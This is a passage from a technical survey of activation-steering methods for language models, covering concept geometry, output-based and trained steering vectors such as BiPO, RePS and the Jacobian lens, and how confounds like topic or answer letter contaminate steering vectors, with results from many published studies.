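To break this link, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words. The cosine similarity moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and stayed near zero for the real ones. The same arithmetic gives −0.24 for a random child half the size of its parent, so the shuffled result is roughly as expected. The real result needs another explanation, such as mammals being as strongly "animal" as other animals.

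Another baseline paired each child with a random parent, which moved the cosine similarity far from zero. Lee and colleagues object that this shift is nearly automatic. If c and p are unrelated, c·p is about zero, so (c − p)·p is about −p·p. If c and p also have equal lengths, the cosine similarity between c − p and p is about −0.71.

According to Golechha and colleagues, the criticised authors argue that some contexts should make both joy and sadness more likely, so the two vectors needn't be opposed. Steering both ways is possible even if the vectors for opposites are at right angles, contrary to the critics' worry. Adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector steers towards joy, and subtracting that difference steers towards sadness.

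The critique undermines right angles and simplices as evidence that a model has organised its concepts by meaning. It doesn't explain the results on held-out words or show that the steering vectors are useless. Even if γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z is small only because there are many dimensions, the average off-target shift is still small.

The critique undermines using right angles to discover which concepts are separable. *When Language Representations Interact* treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two language concepts are approximately separable, but unrelated or badly estimated directions would also give values near zero. Large values are more informative, provided the two concepts' word-pair lists don't share words.

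### Whitening and word statistics

Whitening has some practical support apart from the right angles. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on unembedding vectors and found no coherent features without whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compared concept directions from activations with the covariance of the unembedding vectors in 17 models. In all 17, the concept directions had less weight on the highest-variance directions than a uniform spread would, and in 13 they also had less than matched random directions. Differences between word vectors showed the opposite pattern in the four models tested. This fits the conversion formula qualitatively, because multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ moves weight from high-variance directions to low-variance ones.

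Word co-occurrence may also explain the geometry of hierarchies more simply. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) built word vectors only from how often words occur together. Parent and child categories in these vectors were nearly at right angles, as in Gemma-2B, and shuffling the parents destroyed the pattern. These results count against the claim that the pattern is only an artefact of dimension, but they also mean a model could acquire it without any mechanism for changing one concept independently of another.

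The pattern didn't appear when *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied a similar estimator to texts about mathematical structures, using whitened activations from two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. Over 120 pairs of a concept and a more general one, the cosine similarity that should have been zero was between −0.67 and −0.68. It was −0.70 when unrelated concepts replaced the more general ones, so the vectors contained almost no sign of the hierarchy. These vectors came from texts rather than vocabulary entries, so the result limits how far the pattern extends but doesn't contradict the Gemma experiments.

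### Attribute lattices

A category can also be a combination of attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", a direction and a threshold. An activation has the attribute if its dot product with the direction exceeds the threshold, and a concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives a narrower concept, and keeping only the attributes they share gives a broader one. Ordered from narrower to broader, the concepts form what mathematicians call a lattice.

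Xiong proves that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. However, every table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces one, even if it is filled in at random, so the theorem gives no evidence about how language models represent concepts. The experiments are more informative. For animals in Gemma-7B, the directions recovered attribute labels written by GPT-4o with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 83.2%, compared with 50.1% for a baseline that used averages. Comparing attribute profiles also recovered part of WordNet's hierarchy, with a best F1 score of 77.1%.

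The paper starts from the ratio definition but doesn't use it to estimate directions. Xiong averages last-layer activations over the tokens of each object's names and fits a linear discriminant to the labelled objects, so these directions are probes. The paper tests them on classification and on ranking related concepts, but not on steering. The tests show that researchers can also read combinations of attributes from a model, but they don't show whether adding the "can fly" direction would make a model write about flying animals without also making it write about feathers.

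## Output-based directions at middle layers and for longer responses

The ratio definition gives exact control over the odds between two words, but only for a vector added to the final activation. Researchers usually steer at middle layers, and often for behaviors such as sycophancy that take several sentences to express. They can still use output probabilities to find a vector in these cases, by taking derivatives or by training the vector, but it is no longer guaranteed to have the same effect after every prompt.

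### The gradient at a middle layer

Let h be an activation at a middle layer and Δ = γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) the difference between two words' unembedding vectors. The log-odds of y₁ against y₀ are still λ(x)·Δ, but the final activation λ(x) now depends on h through the remaining layers. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix that records how much each entry of λ(x) changes per unit change in each entry of h. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to h is

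∇ log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = J(x)ᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Adding a small vector αv to h therefore changes the log-odds by about αv·J(x)ᵀΔ. At the final layer, J(x) is the identity matrix, so this approximation becomes the exact formula.

J(x) changes with the context. The rest of the text determines how strongly attention passes information from one token to another, and a unit that responds to changes in h after one prompt may be inactive after the next. The final normalisation also divides by a length that varies. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that a linear map can reproduce a model's computation on a given input almost exactly, but each input needs its own map. J(x) also depends on h, so the approximation gets worse as steering gets stronger.

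The gradient is the direction that raises one pair's log-odds fastest, but it can also change the odds of off-target pairs, which the ratio definition rules out. At the final layer, the gradient for "queen" against "king" is the reading direction for gender, and adding that direction in the four-word toy model also made French words more likely. To meet the ratio definition at a middle layer, v needs a positive dot product with J(x)ᵀΔ for target pairs and a dot product of zero for off-target pairs. Each context adds its own set of these conditions. With 26 off-target concepts and 158 contexts, there are 4,108 off-target conditions, more than the 4,096 entries in a LLaMA-2-7B activation, so no vector can meet them all unless the gradients from different contexts overlap.

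### Averaging over contexts

One option is to average the gradients across contexts. Suppose the gradient of the log-odds of "queen" against "king" is (1, 3) in half of all contexts and (1, −3) in the other half. A step of length one along (1, 3) raises the log-odds by about 3.2 in the first half and lowers them by about 2.5 in the second. A step of the same length along the average, (1, 0), raises them by 1 in both.

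Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use this idea in a method called the Jacobian lens. They average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts and over the effects of each token's activation on its own position and all later ones. If J̄ is the average, the lens vector for a word y is J̄ᵀγ(y). The difference between two words' lens vectors is only approximately the average gradient of their log-odds, because J̄ stops just before the final normalisation. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the effect of normalisation depends on the context, so averaging Jacobians differs from averaging the gradients of logits.

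According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the averaging favors directions that have a large, consistent effect on the output across contexts and token positions. Such a direction can account for very little of the variation in activations. A mean difference does not specifically favor directions that affect the output.

Gurnee and colleagues compared lens vectors with concept vectors built from activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the activation's coordinates along two lens vectors, such as those for "Soccer" and "Rugby". The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. To build each concept vector, they recorded the activation after "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts.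 They split each of these vectors into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a remainder scaled to the same size.

Most of an activation-based vector can therefore have little influence on which word a model names. But the test favors the lens, because the lens is built from effects on word probabilities. The part of the vector with little influence here might matter more for a behavior that no single word expresses.

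Using each context's own gradient avoids the compromise of averaging, but it may not help where steering fails altogether. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) found that, in models that take images as input, Jacobian directions computed for each image or position strengthened steering where it already worked but didn't make it work elsewhere. In some models, the directions could be used to detect a concept, but steering didn't change the output at any strength.

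### From words to whole responses

A model's probability for a response r is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

log P(r | x) = Σ log P(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

In the log-ratio of two responses, log [P(r₁ | x) / P(r₀ | x)], the normalisers cancel only up to and including the first token that differs. If one response begins with "She" and the other with "He", every later token has a different context and therefore a different normaliser. So, unlike with the log-odds of two words, researchers can't use the responses' unembedding vectors alone to calculate how much adding a vector shifts the log-ratio, even at the final layer.

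The log-ratio also depends on response length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a ten-token response is 32 times less likely than a five-token one, and the log-ratio of the longer to the shorter is −3.47. Dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens removes this difference.

### Training on preferred completions

Researchers can instead train v directly on the log-ratio of two responses. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which uses questions q that each come with a response r_T showing the target behavior and a response r_O showing its opposite. Let

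s(v) = log [P_v(r_T | q) / P_v(r_O | q)] − log [P(r_T | q) / P(r_O | q)],

where P_v is the model's probability with v added at every token at a middle layer. This is the change in the log-ratio that steering causes. BiPO minimises the average of −log σ(βs(v)), where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. In a random half of the training steps, it subtracts v and swaps the two responses, so that −v learns to produce the opposite behavior.

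BiPO starts from v = 0, where the loss falls fastest along the average gradient of the log-ratio. Its first step is therefore close to the averaging method, although its optimiser rescales the entries of the gradient. Later steps recompute the gradients with v added, so training accounts for nonlinear effects that a gradient at zero does not capture.

Cao and colleagues criticize contrastive activation addition because the activation at an answer letter may not represent the behavior. In one example, they gave Llama-2-7B-chat a question about secretly keeping buried gold, appended the letter for keeping it and added the wealth-seeking vector. The model still wrote that it "cannot recommend that you claim the wealth". Panickssery and colleagues had found that the model usually justified the appended letter, so this mismatch probably varies by behavior.

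On that model and Mistral-7B-Instruct, BiPO vectors changed the strength of four personas over a wider range than did contrastive activation addition or a version of it that used free-form responses. GPT-4 rated the Llama model's answers from 1 to 4, and the average power-seeking score was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the BiPO vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.459 without steering and stayed between 0.454 and 0.460 with the persona vectors.

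Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) got a different result for this comparison in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They tested Gemma models on AxBench, a benchmark that asks a model to follow an instruction while including an unrelated concept, such as terms about apple trees. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on concept use, instruction following and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

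| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Likelihood training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

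BiPO scored below the mean difference in three of the four comparisons. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO keeps the model too close to its original behavior. Its objective could have this effect. Suppose that the response with the concept starts 60 log units behind the ordinary one, and steering reduces the gap to 20. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, so further training can lower it only slightly, even though the ordinary response is still about 500 million times as likely.

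Their own method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), doesn't measure success by the change from the original log-ratio. For a response r_c with the concept and an ordinary response r, it rewards a high value of

b log P_v(r_c | x) / |r_c| − log P_v(r | x) / |r|,

where |r| is the number of tokens in r. The weight b is log P(r | x) − log P(r_c | x) in the unsteered model, or 1 if that is larger. When the concept makes a response very unlikely, b is large and RePS mostly tries to make that response more likely. A second term trains for suppression. It removes the activation's component along v whenever that component is positive, and rewards the ordinary response.

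The advantage over likelihood training, which only makes r_c more likely, is modest on the larger models. The advantage over the mean difference is much bigger, but the two methods used different data. Wu and colleagues trained RePS on 72 pairs of responses per concept, with both responses in a pair answering the same instruction. They took the mean-difference scores from an earlier study, which used different instructions for texts with and without the concept, so more unrelated features had to cancel in the average. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because ReFT-r1, a trained single-direction method from the same earlier study, scored between 0.401 and 0.633.

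BiPO can work on large models despite these scores. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to increase or decrease how much Llama-3.1-70B seeks a relationship with the user, and found that middle layers worked best. Unlike most AxBench concepts, that behavior has a natural opposite, as do the personas in Cao and colleagues' tests.

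### Training on a single example

Training a direction has drawbacks that averaging activations avoids. *COLD-Steer* (2026) argues that methods such as BiPO need many labelled examples, several passes through the data and a search for good settings. However, a researcher can also train on a single example, using gradient descent to find the v that maximises log P_v(r | x) for one prompt x and one desired response r.

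Cao and colleagues describe an early version from 2022 that trained a separate vector for each sentence and got a model to reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. A vector can do this without representing a general concept. According to *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), Dunefsky and Cohan showed in 2025 that vectors trained on a single example can also change safety-relevant behaviors. The 2026 paper applies the idea to models that take images.

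It is surprising that training on one example works, because the vector has thousands of entries and many different vectors can have the same effect on that example. In the averaging case above, the gradient from the first kind of context raised the log-odds there but lowered them in the other kind. A single training example can't reveal such a reversal, so researchers need to test the vector on other prompts even if they train it on only one.

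### Choosing where to steer

Output probabilities can also determine where to steer, while another method supplies the direction. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduces generative causal mediation, which uses these probabilities to choose which attention heads to steer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

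Take the prompts "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and let the model write a response to each. Then run the prose prompt again, replacing one head's output z with its output on the verse prompt. The head's score is

log P(verse response | prose prompt, z replaced) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, z replaced).

After repeating this for all pairs, the method steers the heads with the highest scores. The formula doesn't subtract the log-ratio without replacement, but that term is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula also doesn't divide by length, so pairs with long responses can have more influence on the ranking.

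Replacing each head's output in turn is slow. A faster method estimates the scores of all heads from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the gradient of the log-ratio by the change in each head's output. The estimate worked as well as the full calculation.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three tasks (refusals, less sycophancy and verse) on models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of prompts per task. A steered response counted as a success only if it got top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The success rate, averaged over all settings, was 40% for both versions, 34% for heads chosen with probes and 27% for random heads.

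The advantage of choosing heads by replacement depended on the steering method. For verse in Qwen1.5-14B, adding mean differences succeeded 28% of the time with heads chosen by replacement and 17% with heads chosen by probes. Overwriting each head's output with its average on verse prompts succeeded 20% of the time with heads chosen by replacement and 45% with heads chosen by probes. On some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering only the chosen ones. Success rates on new datasets ranged from 10–30% for sycophancy to 20–80% for verse, depending on the model.

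### Weighting activations by output probabilities

Two further methods combine averages of activations with information from the output. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use the model's own predictions to decide how much each prompt should contribute to a gender vector. Their prompts contain a sentence about a person and ask for the person's gender. For each prompt x they compute

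sₓ = Pₓ(female) − Pₓ(male),

where each term adds up the next-token probabilities of words such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". Prompts with a score above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 the male group, and the rest the neutral group. The vector for the female group is

v_F = Σ sₓ(hₓ − h̄₀) / Σ sₓ,

where h̄₀ is the average neutral activation. The vector for the male group, v_M, has the same form, and the steering vector is the difference between the two after scaling each to length one. A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1.

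This uses a difference of probabilities, not a ratio, and doesn't require other odds to stay fixed. It needs no human labels, but researchers still have to choose the gender words.

Cyberey and colleagues compared the weighted vector with the plain mean difference on eight chat models with up to 13 billion parameters. They removed each activation's component along one or the other and measured the remaining bias, defined as the root mean square of sₓ on new prompts. The bias averaged 0.57 without intervention, 0.28 with the mean difference and 0.18 with the weighted vector. The weighted vector did better on six models, equally well on one and slightly worse on Ministral-8B. Its largest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, where it reduced the bias from 0.65 to 0.32, compared with only 0.60 for the mean difference.

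As described, the mean difference baseline uses the same female and male groups, so it also depends on output probabilities. The experiment therefore tests the weights and the correction for neutral prompts rather than comparing output-based with activation-based vectors. The two methods also used different layers in most models, which may account for some of the gap between them. Both used late layers, such as layer 37 in Llama-2-13B for the weighted vector, where the relation to the output is simpler than in the middle of the network.

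### Weighting examples by influence

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, weight examples by how much they would teach the model about the concept. They start with prompts that have two possible completions, such as "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall", followed by "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". Their measure of the concept is a log-ratio normalised by length,

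φ = log P(r₊ | x) / |r₊| − log P(r₋ | x) / |r₋|,

where r₊ is the completion with the concept and r₋ the one without. They take the gradient of φ with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations, scale each gradient to length one and average them to get q. The influence of a training text z is

I(z) = −qᵀ(G + δI)⁻¹∇L(z),

where L(z) is the model's loss on z, G measures how sensitive its predictions on ordinary text are to each change in the weights, and δ is a small constant. A text scores highly if training on it would raise φ without much disturbance to other predictions. Dixon and colleagues compute a separate score for each layer and convert the scores into weights that add up to one.

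Their steering step moves each entry a of an activation towards αa + β. They fit α and β so that activations without the concept match the distribution of those with it. If α is 1, the step adds the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it, so the method is a weighted mean difference that can also stretch or shrink each entry. The table shows the effect of the weights on LinEAS, an existing method that trains α and β for all layers together.

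| Test | Unsteered | LinEAS | LinEAS with influence weights | MMLU, LinEAS | MMLU, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a target object, Gemma-2-2B | 0.018 | 0.544 | 0.584 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| Mentions a target object, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.035 | 0.287 | 0.420 | 0.497 | 0.410 |
| Toxic output, Gemma-2-2B | 0.344 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Toxic output, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.101 | 0.052 | 0.554 | 0.554 |

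The toxicity results are the most convincing, because the weights made toxic output rarer without lowering MMLU accuracy. With AcT, a simpler method that calculates α and β by formula, the weights often did more harm. They cut the rate at which Llama mentioned the target object from 0.251 to 0.029 and its MMLU accuracy from 0.431 to 0.289. On TruthfulQA, they raised AcT's accuracy on both models with 32 training pairs but lowered it slightly on both with 1,024.

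Dixon and colleagues found that the examples ranked quite differently by influence than by a score based on mean activation differences, with a correlation of 0.317. They didn't steer with weights from the activation-based score, so the gains could come from giving more weight to clear examples by any sensible measure, not from using output probabilities in particular.

### Do output-based vectors only promote words?

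An output-based vector might raise the probability of words associated with a behavior without producing the behavior. For example, a vector trained to favor "Wait" over "So" could make a model write "Wait" and then continue the same argument. High scores on AxBench don't rule this out, because many of its concepts are groups of words.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that even a vector for a single word can do more than make the model write that word immediately. They added the lens vector for "lightning" while Claude read a message saying that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. Claude used the word where its answer had to name the thought, rather than right away.

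Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) support the objection in a different way. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, they show that a vector can produce a behavior without pointing towards its typical words. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, and computed a mean difference from activations at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, using tokens shortly before backtracking began. Adding this vector to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from Llama-3.1-8B, reliably caused backtracking, but the vector had no significant positive dot product with the unembedding vectors for "wait" and "but". Vectors from later layers did have one, but they steered less well.

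This rules out a direct boost to those words' logits, but not an indirect one. Multiplying a layer-10 vector by unembedding vectors treats J(x) as the identity matrix, which ignores what the later layers do. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mainly by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so the vector must have made such words more likely at some point in the response. A gradient that passes through the later layers and includes later tokens might have detected this indirect effect, but they didn't test one.

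Two of their other findings are harder to reconcile with output-based methods. First, the vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so a gradient at zero, which describes only small changes, could miss its effect. This would be less of a problem for BiPO, which trains at full strength. Second, the vector had no effect on backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B itself, even though it came from that model's activations. Searching for directions by their effect on Llama's output would have given no reason to choose it.

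## Which unintended features each method picks up

Mean differences, probes and word pairs can each produce a vector that changes more than the intended concept. A toy model whose final activations have two entries shows how this happens.

Let w be +1 for a text about a woman and −1 for a text about a man, and let z be +1 for French and −1 for English. The final activation is

h = wu + zv + slight noise, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

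Half of the texts are about women. Three quarters of those are in French, and three quarters of the texts about men are in English, so w and z have a correlation of 0.5. Each female word's unembedding vector is its male partner's plus γ_W = (1, −0.75), and each French word's is its English partner's plus γ_Z = (0, 1.25). Because γ_W·u = 1 and γ_W·v = 0, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" depend only on the person's gender. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" depend only on the language.

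We want to steer gender without changing the language. The average of z is 0.5 in texts about women and −0.5 in texts about men, so the mean difference is 2u + v = (2.6, 0.8). Adding it raises the female log-odds by 2 and the French log-odds by 1.

A least-squares probe is better at reading gender from activations. With almost no noise, its weights are parallel to γ_W, and it predicts gender without using the correlation with language. But adding those weights to an activation lowers the French log-odds by 0.6 for every unit it adds to the female log-odds. This happens because French text raises the first entry of the activation, and the probe's negative second weight cancels that increase. The weights would be the same if gender and language were uncorrelated.

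The ratio-defined direction is (1, 0), whose dot product is zero with γ_Z and positive with γ_W.

| Direction | Vector | Change in female log-odds | Change in French log-odds | Unwanted change per unit of wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probe with little noise | (1, −0.75) | 1.56 | −0.94 | −0.6 |
| Ratio-defined | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean difference, matched prompts | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

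Matching or balancing the prompts by language cancels zv and leaves 2u, which repairs the mean difference completely. It doesn't help the low-noise probe.

Noise and ridge penalties move the probe towards the mean difference. If t is the noise variance in each entry plus λ/n, the unwanted change per unit of wanted change is

(0.5t − 0.45) / (t + 0.75).

This ratio rises from −0.6 at t = 0 towards 0.5 as t grows, passing through zero at t = 0.9. A researcher could therefore tune the penalty until steering with the probe no longer affected language, but would have to measure the language log-odds to do so. The right penalty depends on the correlation in the training texts. With no correlation, the ratio is −0.6/(1 + t), which is not zero for any finite penalty.

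### A planted topic

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how much a mean-based vector picks up a confound planted in real prompts. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topics by clustering activations, and built two equal-sized training sets. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

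The mean-based vector was μ_t − μ_G, where μ_t is the average activation for the target concept and μ_G is the mean of these averages across all concepts. On the skewed set, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so it was mostly a topic vector. Its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

Their remedy, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), keeps only the part of μ_t − μ_G that lies in a subspace of at most a few dozen dimensions. For each concept c, let S_c be the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples. This matrix records how far the examples lie from μ_G in each direction. The leading eigenvectors of

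S_t − r × (the average of S_c over the other concepts)

span the subspace, and r sets how strongly the other concepts count against a direction. If examples of many concepts vary in topic, the subtraction penalises the topic direction, and the researcher doesn't need to label any topics.

| Vector | Score, natural topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
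| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Mean-based, topic component removed | – | 0.583 | 0 |

The last row uses topic labels to subtract the vector's component along the topic direction, so its cosine is zero by construction.

The fall in the mean-based score is strong evidence that a skewed dataset can ruin a vector. The cosines are harder to interpret, because a zero cosine with an unwanted feature guarantees a harmless vector only if the wanted and unwanted contributions are at right angles. In the toy model, the correct direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with v, the contribution of language to the activation. Subtracting the component along v from the mean difference gives (1.28, −0.96), which has a cosine of zero with v but is parallel to the probe and lowers the French log-odds by 0.6 per unit of gender. The good score in the last row suggests that subtraction did little damage in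 the real model, but it doesn't measure how much the steered text drifted towards the topic.

CCS can also identify a nuisance only if it occurs in the examples of other concepts. If every example of the target came from a legal document and no example of another concept did, legal language would increase only S_t, and CCS would treat it as part of the target.

On the full benchmarks, CCS beat the plain mean difference and five other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. On AxBench, CCS scored 0.36 to 0.47 points above the mean difference. Choosing the subspace size and r separately for each concept accounted for 0.14 to 0.19 points of CCS's AxBench scores. Prompting still scored higher on AxBench, at 0.97 to 1.05.

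An example from Qwen3-8B illustrates what the filter removes. For a concept about dates in computer programs, Xenos and colleagues multiplied each vector by the unembedding vectors and listed the highest-scoring tokens. These were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests" for the plain mean difference, and fragments of code for handling dates and times for CCS. The comparison did not include probes or output-based directions.

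### Removing noise is not removing a confound

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) filters the activations before computing a vector. It splits each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, keeps the k features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, and sets the others to zero. It then fits a probe or computes a mean difference on the activations rebuilt from the remaining features.

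This should remove features that differ between the groups only by chance. It would not remove a feature that accompanies the concept throughout the dataset, because that feature differs greatly between the groups and so passes the filter. In the toy model, the average of z differs between the groups by half as much as the average of w, so language could easily pass too.

The gains were also uneven. The success rate was the increase in the share of answers showing the desired behavior, measured on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts for each of six behaviors. For the mean difference, it averaged 19.7% without the filter and between 19.0% and 23.3% with it, depending on k. For the probe, it averaged 17.3% without the filter and between 12.3% and 16.3% with it, so no single k improved the average. The filtered probe did beat the original on four behaviors when the best k was chosen for each, but one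 prompt changes a behavior's success rate by two percentage points, so choosing the best of four settings can produce an apparent gain by luck.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues put the discarded features back at increasing strength, and steering generally got worse. That supports their claim that irrelevant features weaken a vector. But a confound can make a vector look stronger if the test contains the same confound as the training data.

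### The answer letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of such a case. It used NormBank, a collection of judgments about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a situation. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. The two prompts in each pair shared the setting and behavior and differed only in a detail such as the person's role.

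Despite this matching, the vectors had a confound. Every prompt offered the same options, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the audit recorded the activation just before the model's answer. A vector from taboo to expected could therefore contain a change of judgment, a switch from preparing to write "A" to preparing to write "C", or both. In contrastive activation addition, the effect of the letters cancels out if each letter is the desired answer equally often. It could not cancel out in the audit because each label always had the same letter.

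To separate the effect of the letter from that of the label, the audit kept each vector fixed and changed which label went with which letter in the test questions. The table shows how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the letter that had originally marked the target, and towards the label that the vector was meant to promote. The numbers are changes in log-odds, averaged over three pairs of labels and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

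| Labels of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A test with only the original letters would have shown a shift of 4.63, which would have looked like a success. We can estimate how much of that shift came from norms rather than letters by averaging the columns. Each label appears at each letter in two of the six rows, so a vector that affected only letters would average zero in the last column. The actual average is about 1.0, compared with 3.6 for the letters, so the vectors carried some information about norms, but the effect of the letters was more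 than three times as large.

Further tests used X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3 as the options and put the rows in every order. The vectors followed the identifier more than its place in the list, though the effect was weaker for these new identifiers. The labels had the larger effect in Qwen2.5-7B, by 2.20 to 1.55, while the letters did in the other three models.

The effect on letters depended on the layer and position the activation came from. With vectors of equal length, the effect on labels was larger halfway through the network, and the effect on letters was larger at three quarters of the depth. Taking the activation at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, cut the effect on letters by 98%. It also cut the already small effect on labels by more than half, so the resulting vector had little effect on either.

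Removing the letters from a finished vector didn't work either. Gao and colleagues used the gradients of the log-odds between letters to find a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions. The part of the vector inside this subspace had 15.4% of the squared length and produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The part outside it produced almost no letter effect, but it didn't move the labels any better than the full vector.

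Balancing the training prompts helped, for the same reason it did in the toy model. They built a vector under each of the six assignments of labels to letters and averaged the six. Across all combinations of labels, identifiers and row orders, the original vectors had shifted letters by 0.58 more than labels, while the balanced ones shifted labels by 0.96 more than letters. When the model had to write out the label itself, balancing raised the shift from 2.85 to 3.91.

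Output-based directions had the problem too. The average gradient of the log-odds between two letters, scaled to the length of the mean difference, affected the letters almost twice as much as the mean difference did. The difference between the letters' unembedding vectors had about 70% of the mean difference's effect. This is unsurprising, since the letters defined both directions. The gradient for "expected" against "taboo" would represent the output-based approach more fairly. The result still matters in practice because log-odds are easy to measure on multiple-choice answers, which makes it tempting to compute gradients there.

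The finding doesn't extend to every dataset. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the letters again had the larger effect overall, with Qwen again the exception. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions that people judged bad, acceptable or good, the labels had the larger effect under all five new assignments. That experiment took its vectors from earlier layers in three of the four models, which could explain the difference, given how the letter effect grew with depth. (Answer-position bias also varies from one dataset to another.)

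### Contrasts built from clues

Researchers can try to remove confounds when they write the prompts. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways positive and negative prompts often differ by accident: length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing. Its method steers from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank", and generates the contrasts automatically.

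Each prompt asks the model to guess a word from clues. The clues for "bank" might be "money, finance, teller, account", and those for "treasury" might be "money, finance, bonds, reserve". Both prompts word the question the same way, and the shared clues keep them in the same subject area. GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Filters then drop pairs that give away the answer, differ in length by more than two tokens, contain unsuitable clues or nearly duplicate other pairs, leaving about 130.

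Another filter drops a pair of lists if a probe can't tell their activations apart. This filter is less helpful against confounds, because an accidental difference between the lists would make them easier to tell apart and so more likely to pass.

Wang and colleagues also built a vector from sycophancy to honesty in this way and compared it with contrastive activation addition on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored honest disagreement from 0 to 2. On prompts where the user made a misleading claim, the score was 0.39 without steering, 1.24 with contrastive activation addition and 1.54 with the clue-based vector. On prompts where agreeing was the right response, such as a remark that exercise is good for the heart, the scores were 0.12, 0.62 and 0.30, respectively. The clue-based vector therefore caused less needless disagreement than contrastive activation addition, even though it increased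 disagreement with misleading claims more.

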